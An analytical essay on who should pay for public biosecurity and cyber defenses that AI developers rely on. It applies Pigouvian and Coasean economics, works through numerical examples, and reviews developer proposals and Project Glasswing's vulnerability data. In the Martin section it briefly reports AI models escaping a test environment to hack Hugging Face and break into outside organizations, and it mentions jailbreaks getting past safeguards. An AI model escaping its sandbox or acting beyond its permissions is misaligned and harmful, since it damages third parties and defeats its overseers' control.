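# Who Pays for the Public Defenses That AI Developers Rely On

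## When relying on a public defense is an externality

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, programs that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or work on a dangerous virus. Before a company releases a model, it has to judge how much harm misuse could do. That depends partly on its own precautions, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. It also depends on people the company does not employ, including epidemiologists who detect outbreaks, firms that make DNA to order and check what their customers are buying, government teams that help victims of cyberattacks, and volunteers who repair widely used software.

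A public defense is a service or institution outside the developer that prevents, detects or limits an attack. "Public" refers to who benefits. Taxpayers fund some of these defenses, while private companies and unpaid volunteers support others. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) relies on a defense if it judges a model safe enough to release partly because it expects the defense to stop or limit misuse. Whether the developer should pay for the defense is a new case of a problem economists have debated for a century.

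### How a release decision counts on a defense

For the most serious kinds of misuse, the defenses that matter most are public health, screening and cyber response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists defenses against biological attacks that include systems that flag dangerous genetic sequences before anyone makes them, early detection networks, quarantines, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Its examples for cyberattacks include regular checks for weaknesses, automatic shutdowns that isolate infected machines, and offline backups that let victims rebuild without paying a ransom. The report describes cyber incident response as relatively mature, but it finds little concrete evidence on how well most of these defenses work against harms that AI makes easier.

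*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model leads to damage as a chain: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. A developer can act on the early links by withholding a capability or restricting access to it. The paper calls action on the later links adaptation. In one of its examples, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails and steal a company's files, and the adaptation falls to parties other than the developer. The target company could hide its staff's contact details, train them to spot the emails and plant false documents on its servers. A government could make working for whoever bought the files less attractive to knowledgeable staff.

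Bernardi and colleagues favor adaptation partly because, without it, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from freely downloadable models is to restrict their release. Adapting to allow more openness may be a good trade for society, but the developer gets to release its model while the target company pays to train its staff.

A developer can rely on a defense without naming it. One way to decide whether to release a model is to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose a model can explain how to assemble a virus from mail-order DNA. It adds little risk if every DNA supplier would refuse the order, and much more if some would fill it. Any estimate of its marginal risk therefore includes an estimate of how well suppliers screen orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk,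 each acceptable on its own, can compound over successive releases into a large one, and this caution applies to defenders too.

### Externalities, public goods and corrective charges

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it, and that no price reflects. The British economist Arthur Pigou described the idea, without using the word, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Someone provides a service to a paying customer and, in doing so, helps or harms people outside the sale, and nobody can collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the harm. For example, factory smoke dirties a town's washing, and motor cars wear out the roads. Pigou's most useful example here is the alcohol trade. Borrowing a point from Bernard Shaw, he held that a proper reckoning of the trade's value to society should subtract the extra costs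 in "policemen and prisons" that it makes necessary. Police are a public defense, and on this reasoning the alcohol trade is responsible only for what it adds to their budget.

A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian tax, is a tax or fee equal to the harm an activity does to others. Whoever pays it weighs that harm along with their own costs. Pigou's examples included the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol, and Britain's petrol duty and motor licence tax, whose proceeds went to the roads. He also cited a rule in Britain's National Insurance Act. When a district had an exceptionally high sickness rate, the scheme could charge the extra expense to an employer, local authority or water company whose neglect had caused it.

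Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that when a frontier model makes cyberattacks easier, victims and institutions bear most of the costs through direct losses, legal burdens, and spending on insurance and stronger security. Developers do not fully account for these costs when deciding on release and access. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, make a similar case for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and propose using a tax on AI to fund the extra monitoring needed to keep the public as safe as before.

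A public good is a related but narrower idea. It is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Pigou's example, taken from Henry Sidgwick, is a lighthouse, since it is hard to collect a toll from the ships it guides. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, attribute this to free-riding. Each company or country knows it can enjoy the safety others pay for, so it spends less than it would if it had to rely on itself.

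When a developer relies on a public defense, others may bear residual harm, which is the damage an attack still does after the defenses have acted. They may also bear response costs, which are what governments and other defenders spend on detecting, containing and repairing an attack, apart from the victims' losses. And they may bear the consequences of dropped precautions, the safeguards the developer would have bought had the defense not existed. Dropped precautions lead to more frequent attacks, and so to more residual harm and response work, so adding their consequences as a separate item would count the same damage twice. Dropping a precaution can also be the right decision, as it may be for a farmer near a good fire station who leaves sprinklers out of his barn.

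### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone uses its model in a catastrophic attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. The attack would do $100 billion of damage, or $50 billion if a public defense works. These numbers are invented to show where each cost comes from.

The safeguard lowers the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, so each year it saves society, on average, 0.1% of the damage an attack would cause. That is $100 million without the defense and $50 million with it. Both exceed the safeguard's $40 million cost, so society should want it in either case. But because the defense halves the safeguard's value, a safeguard that cost $70 million would be worth buying only where no defense worked.

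Now take a developer that is legally liable for all the damage but can lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it owns. The safeguard saves this developer 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year, so it declines to spend $40 million. The public defense doesn't affect this decision, because the damage is far above $20 billion with or without it.

A firm in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could order, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as they would one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer similarly decides whether to release a model and, if it does, how much to spend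 on safeguards.

The shortfall depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, and Shavell showed that this gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, the developer would need $40 billion at stake under strict liability before the safeguard paid for itself. Under negligence, if a court treated the safeguard as due care, a developer with the safeguard would owe nothing. A developer without it and with $20 billion at stake would face a 0.2% yearly chance of losing that amount, an expected loss of $40 million a year, which equals the cost of the safeguard. With slightly more than $20 billion at stake, it would buy the safeguard.

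Real developers may have more to lose than their current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law and economics paper on insuring frontier AI, notes that large firms are judgment-proof only against very large catastrophes. It also reviews a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well. If a lawsuit is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the owners may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the more likely cause, they take less care than limited assets alone would predict. The second case would apply to a developer that worried more about its competitors than about lawsuits from victims.

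Moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss, is a separate problem that can affect even a developer rich enough to pay for everything. Suppose the defense does not exist yet and would cost the government $80 million a year, and that the developer must pay for all the damage. The table shows society's yearly cost under each arrangement, in millions of dollars.

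| Arrangement | Safeguard | Public defense | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Safeguard only | 40 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Defense only | 0 | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Both | 40 | 80 | 50 | 170 |

The safeguard alone is the cheapest arrangement, but the developer will not buy it. If it did, the defense would save only $50 million a year, and the government would not build it. If the developer declines, the defense would save $100 million, and the government will build it. The developer's expected damages are $100 million in both cases, so it gains nothing from the safeguard and declines. The public then spends $80 million on the defense, and society as a whole is $40 million a year worse off than with the safeguard alone. Making the developer liable for every dollar of damage does not prevent this, because the developer still does not pay for the defense.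 If the government billed the developer for the $80 million, the developer would buy the safeguard.

The insurance paper discusses a closely related problem that economists call charity hazard. Governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster, and they often fail to charge for the relief everyone expects. This expectation can amount to a government backstop, which is an explicit or implied public promise to cover losses above what companies and insurers can pay.

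### Defenses that reliance uses up

So far the example treats the defense as a single thing with a yearly price, but defenses differ in what happens to them when one more developer relies on them. Suppose a health agency keeps a vaccine design on file against a particular virus. If a second company, or a tenth, releases a model partly because the design exists, the design is as good as it was before, so the efficient charge for reliance alone is close to zero. A higher charge would discourage some worthwhile releases and save the agency nothing.

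The design is still not free, because someone had to pay for the research and someone will have to pay for doses if an attack comes. Victims would also still suffer losses, and a corrective charge on that remaining harm would still make sense. Paying for the research, however, is a question of finance. A government can fund it from general taxes or from a levy, a compulsory payment by an industry that is reserved for a stated purpose.

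An incident responder who spends a week restoring one hospital's network can't help anyone else that week. A responder who helps anyone for free is like an ocean fishery, which Blomquist and colleagues class as a common good, meaning that it is open to everyone and each use leaves less for others. An efficient charge for a responder's time would reflect the help that other victims go without.

In the worked example, suppose that holding the damage to $50 billion takes $2 billion of emergency work. The expected response cost is then $4 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. Both figures are small compared with the $50 million of expected damage that the safeguard prevents, so a developer that paid only for responders' time would still not pay for most of the harm. For frequent, smaller attacks, where cleanup may cost as much as the loss itself, response costs could be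 a much larger share of the harm.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates the same distinction with a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighboring farmer's crops. A fence costs $9 a year. Once it is up, extra steers do no further damage, though a bigger herd may need a stronger fence because more animals lean on it at once. The vaccine design remains just as effective however many developers rely on it, while response teams need more capacity as reliance grows. Many defenses fall in between. A disease laboratory, for example, can take on extra samples at little cost until it reaches capacity.

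### Objections

Developers pay taxes, which fund health agencies and cyber-response teams. This is a good reply to the charge that they free-ride on services that exist for everyone. A chemical plant also relies on the fire brigade, and nobody thinks it owes a special fee for that. But taxes do little to address the incentive problem. Ordinary company taxes depend on profit and, as Faivre and Cen note, apply equally to socially beneficial and harmful gains. The developer in the example pays the same tax whether or not it buys the safeguard. Some defenses are also not funded by taxes, such as the work of volunteers who fix software on weekends.

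Most of these defenses also serve other purposes. Health agencies would watch for influenza even if AI did not exist, and police and response teams also deal with ordinary crime. This objection seriously weakens the story of the $80 million defense, which the government built solely because one developer had declined a safeguard. Where a defense would exist anyway, only the addition to its work counts as a cost of AI, just as only the extra police counted as a cost of the drink trade. That addition may be close to nothing for a surveillance network and large for a team that answers calls for help, but measuring it for the team requires separating the calls that AI caused from those that would have come in anyway.

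The attacker commits the crime and ought to pay for it. A developer could argue that a user's "jailbreak", which tricks a model past its safeguards, is a *novus actus interveniens*, the legal term for an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation between the defendant and the harm. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer would have to prove who the user was and that a jailbreak took place, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient, and the defense should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks. The proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers more. It would shield participating developers from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over what users do with their models, but leave them liable for what their own internal systems do.

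Blame and incentives are separate matters, however. The attacker may be abroad, unidentified or penniless, and punishing the attacker does not change what the developer gains by buying a safeguard. Pigou's publican committed none of the drinkers' offenses. The objection does establish a limit, though. Criminals also use electricity and telephones, and charging every supplier for every crime would be absurd. A charge makes sense only when a supplier's own decisions can lower the odds of an attack at a cost below the damage prevented.

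AI also helps defenders. A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's owner, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between the two as uncertain. Consistency requires counting external benefits as well as external costs. Pan and Cheng accept this and would let developers offset their charge with money, or with tools that help governments detect weapons programs. Defenders who buy the tools at market price have already paid the developer for much of the benefit, so only the unpriced part deserves a credit. A safeguard can also be worth adding to a model that already does more good than harm. In the example, with the defense working, the safeguard is worth $10 million a year more than it costs, whatever else the model does for defenders. If it also blocked legitimate security or medical research worth more than that, it would not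 be worth adding. Bernardi and colleagues raise the same difficulty about limiting a model's knowledge of virology, which could hinder scientists who fight disease.

Coase's objection is the most fundamental, because it denies that a single party causes the harm. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door. The disturbance depends on both the machinery and the consulting room, and stopping the confectioner to spare the doctor harms the confectioner. Coase therefore asks which harm is more serious. By the same reasoning, a cyberattack on a hospital needs both a capable model and a hospital that runs outdated software, and withholding the model harms everyone who would have used it well.

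Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the law's choice of who is liable would not change what gets produced. If a herd were large enough to justify a fence, the fence would be built either way, and the law would decide only whether the cattle-raiser or the farmer paid the $9. But Coase thought costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, because people have to find each other, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its word. He allowed that government regulation might do better when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people, but warned that regulators are fallible and that doing nothing is often best.

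Bargaining over AI misuse is extremely difficult because the victims do not know who they are until the attack has happened, so no group of hospitals can pay a developer in advance to add a safeguard. The law's choice of who pays therefore probably affects what gets built. Coase's lesson is that this choice should depend on which precaution is cheaper, not only on who caused the harm. If the safeguard cost $60 million and the defense $30 million, the defense alone would be the cheapest arrangement, at $130 million a year, and the developer would be right to rely on it.

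### Questions for each defense

The attacker helps cause the cost, and the developer, the victim and the defender may too. Identifying who causes it matters mainly for finding whose decision could reduce it at the least expense. The cost may now fall on someone else, such as a DNA supplier that loses a sale or a volunteer who loses an evening. The developer chooses the release date and the safeguards, and the people who staff the defense usually have no say in either.

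A charge could be meant to change the developer's conduct or to fund the defense. Faivre and Cen stress that taxes can do either and that the purpose should determine the design. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion to lose and a working defense, an attack would leave $30 billion of damage that the developer cannot pay for. A corrective charge on that remainder would be $60 million a year without the safeguard and $30 million with it. The safeguard already saves the developer $20 million, so the $30 million reduction makes it worth $50 million, and the developer buys it. Setting that charge requires someone to know that the safeguard cuts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, and Faivre and Cen class the probability of rare catastrophes among the hardest things to measure. A flat fee of $60 million requires no such knowledge and would cover three-quarters of the cost of the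 defense, but the developer would pay it and still decline the safeguard.

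## What developers ask governments to provide

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals, written mainly for the US federal government, that included defenses against biological and cyber attacks. The public defense in the worked example had a price, but neither company put a price on any defense it proposed, and both left largely open who should pay. Their requests are also harder to trace to anyone's decision than the defense in the example, which the government built because one developer had declined a safeguard.

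### The June proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has two parts. The first sets out what developers should have to do, including testing their most capable models for catastrophic risks, publishing the results, engaging outside evaluators and protecting the models from theft. The second covers what Anthropic calls societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Anthropic wants governments to start work now on surveillance systems, stockpiles and response teams because these take years to build.

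Thirteen of Anthropic's resilience measures concern biological threats. The company wants surveillance that can detect any pathogen, including new ones, and forensic teams that can trace an attack to its source. It recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and investing in factories and clinical trial plans so that a new vaccine could be produced quickly. It would also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders.

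Another 15 measures concern cyberattacks. They include money for maintaining open-source software (software whose code anyone may use and adapt), engineers and shared security centers for operators such as water utilities and regional hospitals, and a reserve of power grid equipment that is slow to replace. Anthropic also wants governments to fund the national cyber agency so that it can handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as it does today, each in under seven days. These reports tell software owners about flaws that attackers could use.

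Anthropic attributes the increase to frontier models finding flaws faster than the existing system can absorb them. The company is thus linking extra work for a public defense to products like its own, and Pigou's reasoning about alcohol and policemen implies that the industry should bear the cost of such work. Not all of the extra work is a cost to society, since an owner who learns of a flaw can fix it, but somebody still has to process the reports. In the United States that work would fall largely to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which lost about a third of its staff in 2025, according to Reuters reporting carried in 凤凰网's *OpenAI等100多家公司发表联名信 呼吁全社会集体防御AI黑客攻击* (2026).

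The resilience plan in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is much shorter. OpenAI asks policymakers to invest in "AI-enabled biodefense, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure protection, and rapid response systems". It wants agencies to study further ideas, such as plans for containing a dangerous model, and estimate their cost. Its most detailed spending request is for Congress to make permanent and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

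The table shows what the two companies wrote about the cost of their main requests.

| Request | Company | Where the cost would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance for any pathogen | Anthropic | No payer named |
| Respirator stockpiles | Anthropic | No payer named |
| Rapid vaccine production | Anthropic | No payer named |
| Screening of DNA orders | Anthropic | DNA suppliers, through a legal duty |
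| Handling 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports | Anthropic | The national cyber agency, with no source named for its money |
| Security staff for utilities, schools and hospitals | Anthropic | No payer named |
| Faster software fixes in critical infrastructure | Anthropic | Operators, through a legal duty, with funding for better tools from an unnamed source |
| AI-enabled biodefense and cybersecurity | OpenAI | "Policymakers should invest" |
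| A stronger CAISI | OpenAI | Federal appropriations |
| Annual audits of developers | OpenAI | The developers, who would hire the auditors |
| Independent evaluation of models | Anthropic | Government money or pooled funding, possibly from a common industry fund |

Anthropic asks governments to fund something in ten of its 28 resilience measures, but none of the ten identifies where the money should come from. Anthropic writes that resilience requires "governments, industry, and civil society working in concert", but it doesn't say how they should split the cost. When it assigns a cost to a specific party, that party is a DNA supplier, an infrastructure operator or a software vendor. AI developers would mostly be beneficiaries of the resilience measures, receiving legal protection for sharing threat information, government help in designing safeguards for the wide release of cyber tools,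 and funded partnerships with biodefense institutes.

OpenAI's plan has a similar feature, because governments that invest in "AI-enabled" defenses would presumably buy some of them from AI developers. The money could still be well spent, but a developer can gain revenue from the same spending that limits the harm from its models.

The industry fund in the table's last row comes from the first part of Anthropic's framework and is meant to keep evaluators independent. An evaluator who depends on one developer's fees has a reason to go easy on that developer, and pooling the money weakens that incentive. Anthropic does not propose such a fund for surveillance, stockpiles or the cyber agency, and OpenAI proposes no industry fund.

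A legislature that wanted a fund for defenses could identify who contributes by using a definition Anthropic has already written. It covers the companies that the first part of Anthropic's proposal would bind, which train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The two companies differ more on who should control a release. Anthropic suggests several ways an agency could block or penalize the release of a model that poses a significant catastrophic risk. OpenAI would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would still decide how much risk the public defenses have to handle, and governments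 would invest in making those defenses strong enough.

### Decisions that count on outside defenses

A company can ask for a defense without relying on it. The company relies on an outside defense when that defense changes the precautions the company itself takes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks, contains a clear example.

Google defines levels of dangerous ability and recommends how well developers should protect the weights of a model that reaches each level. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run a copy with the safeguards removed. The recommendations use a numbered security scale from the research organization RAND. For a model that could greatly assist serious cyberattacks, Google recommends "level 2+", which includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

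Google acknowledges that governments with far greater resources might want to steal such a model, which would be a reason for a higher security level. But it concludes that higher levels are probably not warranted, citing "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft and the harm that tighter security would do to innovation. Social adaptation is much the same as the adaptation by potential victims that Bernardi and colleagues described.

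By the same reasoning, the $70 million safeguard in the worked example was no longer worth buying once a public defense had halved its value. The reasoning may well be correct, but Google counts what tighter security would cost developers and not what adaptation would cost everyone else. If hospitals and small firms had to spend heavily to adapt to a stolen model, the full comparison could favor tighter security. Google notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended level, so the passage shows how it reasons about the minimum, and not necessarily which measures it hasn't taken.

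Google's other recommendations follow the same logic. It cites "the viability of social defenses" as a reason against costly security for models that could manipulate people at scale. For models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it is concerned that defenses are difficult to build, but still recommends level 2+ because the amateurs whom such a model would help most probably couldn't steal it. For a model that could fully automate AI research, Google warns of catastrophe if no effective defense exists, and recommends level 4 despite the expense.

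All of this concerns theft. The factors Google may consider before releasing a model to the public include the likely consequences of misuse and the record of past incidents, but no outside defenses. Google would accept weaker safeguards where the record shows few attempts. Defenders help produce that record, though. If good incident response has discouraged attackers or limited the damage, a developer that consults the record is relying on the responders, even if it doesn't mention them.

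Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For stronger models, the argument relies on filters that block dangerous answers in real time, manual vetting of customers who are exempt from the filters, and payments of up to $45,000 to outsiders who find a way around the filters. For weaker models, it relies on their limited ability to help an attacker. The published argument does not rely on DNA screening, disease surveillance or vaccines, though Anthropic redacted some passages.

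Anthropic says it concentrates on prevention because robust defenses against biological weapons are difficult to build, whereas defenders can mount them against cyberattacks. So it did not use public health to justify a lower rating in its most serious category of misuse. Public health does indirectly affect its estimates of harm. To convey how bad an attack could be, Anthropic cites estimates of what Covid-19 cost, including $13.8 trillion in lost output. Health agencies fought that pandemic, so the figure already reflects whatever protection they provided.

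A company may end up relying on outside barriers without planning to. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, its biological filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors that vetted them lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The February rating, which relied on the filters, was made during this period.

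Anyone who got dangerous advice from the model in those months would still have needed materials, equipment and skill. Harvard's Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, specialized equipment and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers to misuse, and warns that unscreened vendors and orders split into fragments can weaken them. Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has written that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized laboratory kits may have lowered material barriers that used to act as a "passive" biodefense. That protection existed because the work was expensive and difficult, not because anyone funded it as a defense, and it shrinks as biotechnology improves.

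Cyberattacks receive less attention in Anthropic's risk reports. The February report covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no section on cyber misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called it odd that the August edition still left cyber risks out of its core threats, but accepted that there is an argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic chooses its priority threats partly by how hard it is to get early warning and respond, so cyberattacks will rank lower on that criterion if the world's incident responders are better. Anthropic takes precautions against cyber misuse elsewhere, and it held its Claude Mythos Preview model back from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

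### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organizations signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months and that defenders had limited time to prepare. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the card companies Visa and Mastercard among the signatories.

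The signatories are more specific about money than Anthropic and OpenAI were in June. They ask governments to "fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget". They also ask frontier AI companies for "significant funding", access to models, training and hands-on help, especially for poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure. They don't specify amounts, deadlines or how to tell whether a company has done its part.

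Many of the joint letter's signatories are potential victims rather than AI developers. When a bank or a car manufacturer asks for public spending on cyber defense, it wants help with a risk it did little to create. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both sell the technology and could help fund the response, and a joint letter makes it hard to see how much each group is offering. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, pointed out that the European Union was about to make much of what the letter urges compulsory. From 11 September, its Cyber Resilience Act would require vulnerability reports within 24 hours.

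In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it a legitimate criticism that frontier companies create significant problems as they advance their products, then write letters calling on others, usually governments and increasingly the security industry, to deal with the consequences. He was responding partly to James Lyne, who runs the security training organization SANS and had complained that the letter gave little detail on how the work would get done and by whom.

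Martin also accepts that many AI leaders are acting in good faith, and he credits the companies with releasing their most capable models carefully. In September he thought there was very little evidence that attackers had used AI to do serious damage. He allowed that this could change, since the newest models are far more capable, but thought cost and limited access still held attackers back. He also noted that some security teams felt overwhelmed by reports of flaws that hardly mattered. The letter's signatories themselves blame longstanding bugs, unpatched software and weak authentication for leaving systems exposed, which suggests that the victim may be able to prevent many attacks more cheaply than anyone else.

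Martin wants the companies to offer a workable proposal for legal accountability when AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, do harm online. He had particular incidents in mind. The Irish Times reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organizations during a test. These cases remove one objection to making developers pay, that the criminal behind an attack should pay instead. No criminal was behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could have prevented both the attack and the cleanup by running its test differently.

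### Public provision and private payment

Developers have a strong case that governments should run most of these defenses. OpenAI writes that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing and the ability to coordinate with other countries. OpenAI was explaining why the United States should lead in governing AI, but the argument applies at least as well to defenses. A software company can't order a water utility to fix its systems by a certain date, quarantine travelers or arrest a hacker. Agencies also need to be free to criticize the companies whose products they deal with, which is harder if those companies pay the agencies' staff directly.

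These arguments are about who should provide a defense and don't determine who should pay for it. Britain's petrol duty, one of Pigou's examples, charged motorists for roads that public authorities built. The need for independence is not a decisive obstacle to industry funding either, since Anthropic's common fund for evaluators is a way to take an industry's money without letting any single company control it.

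The companies' other argument bears more directly on who should pay. Anthropic wants resilience "wherever the capability originates", and notes that its biological measures would also protect against natural outbreaks. If an attacker used a freely downloadable model from a developer in another country, no safeguard at Anthropic or OpenAI would have stopped the attack, and charging those two companies would make them pay for a decision they did not make. This is a good reason not to charge them the full cost of respirators, which governments would have wanted after Covid-19 even without AI. The argument is much weaker for the surge in vulnerability reports, which Anthropic itself attributes to frontier models, and it does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, whose source is known.

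Developers can ask for public funding and still pay part of the cost themselves. Both companies accept obligations that would cost them money, such as audits and testing, and both signed a letter that asks companies like them for significant funding. Some developers already donate money and tools to defenders. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading developers set up, counts such help as a safety measure, with a category for giving governments and other defenders information, tools and capabilities.

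Unless Congress creates a dedicated source of money, federal agencies run mainly on general taxes and borrowing, so the public pays when developers ask the government to fund the national cybersecurity agency without saying who should pay. In June, neither company proposed a compulsory contribution from developers or came out against one. Both opposed blanket immunity from lawsuits, but liability makes a company pay for damage after an attack. In the worked example, a developer that was liable for every dollar of damage still had no reason to spare the public the cost of the defense.

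The size of a company's request is also a poor guide to how much it relies on others. Anthropic asks for 13 biological measures, but its February rating of biological risk does not count any public defense as reducing that risk. Google's safety framework is not a funding request, yet it relies on other people's cyber defenses to justify a lower minimum level of security for Google's own models.

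## Project Glasswing and the cost of fixing what AI finds

In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest hacking model, to selected defenders so that they could repair flaws before attackers got similar models. When Anthropic asked in June for a cyber agency that could handle many times more vulnerability reports, it could draw on two months of its own results. The company also publishes running counts of the flaws it reports, which show how far repair lags behind discovery and who does the work.

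### From discovery to installation

An attacker might use a software vulnerability to read someone's files or crash a server, and many important vulnerabilities are in open-source components that companies use in their products for free. A component's maintainers decide what goes into it, and volunteers maintain the vast majority of this software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

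Anthropic starts by running a model over a project's code many times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

Someone has to confirm that each finding is real, so Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic then contacts the maintainers privately, because a public announcement would also alert attackers. By custom, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch (a correction to the code) if one comes out sooner.

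The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters in practice, write and test a patch, and release a new version. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it quickly, because the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's security team turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

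| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | A model | Anthropic |
| Checking that it is real | Outside security firms, or the maintainers if the report arrives unchecked | Anthropic, or the maintainers with their time |
| Writing and releasing a patch | The maintainers | An employer or sponsor in some cases, otherwise nobody |
| Installing the patch | Every organization that runs the software | Each organization, including public agencies |

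A company that finds flaws in its own product has staff to fix them and pays for every step except installation by its customers. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In April it fixed 423 security bugs in all, with more than 100 people contributing code, according to opub's *Mythos found the bugs. Who pays for the fixes?* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that customers of the company's security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explained that businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

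### Seven months of findings

Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. After about a month, they had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often patch their own products without announcing it.

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is a separate effort with public results. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table's May figures also draw on Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and its November figures come from the current dashboard,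 which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

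Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low May figure: most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without publishing a notice, and the model was adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

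In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that he found something "fishy" in how few flaws had patches, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details that would let others check.

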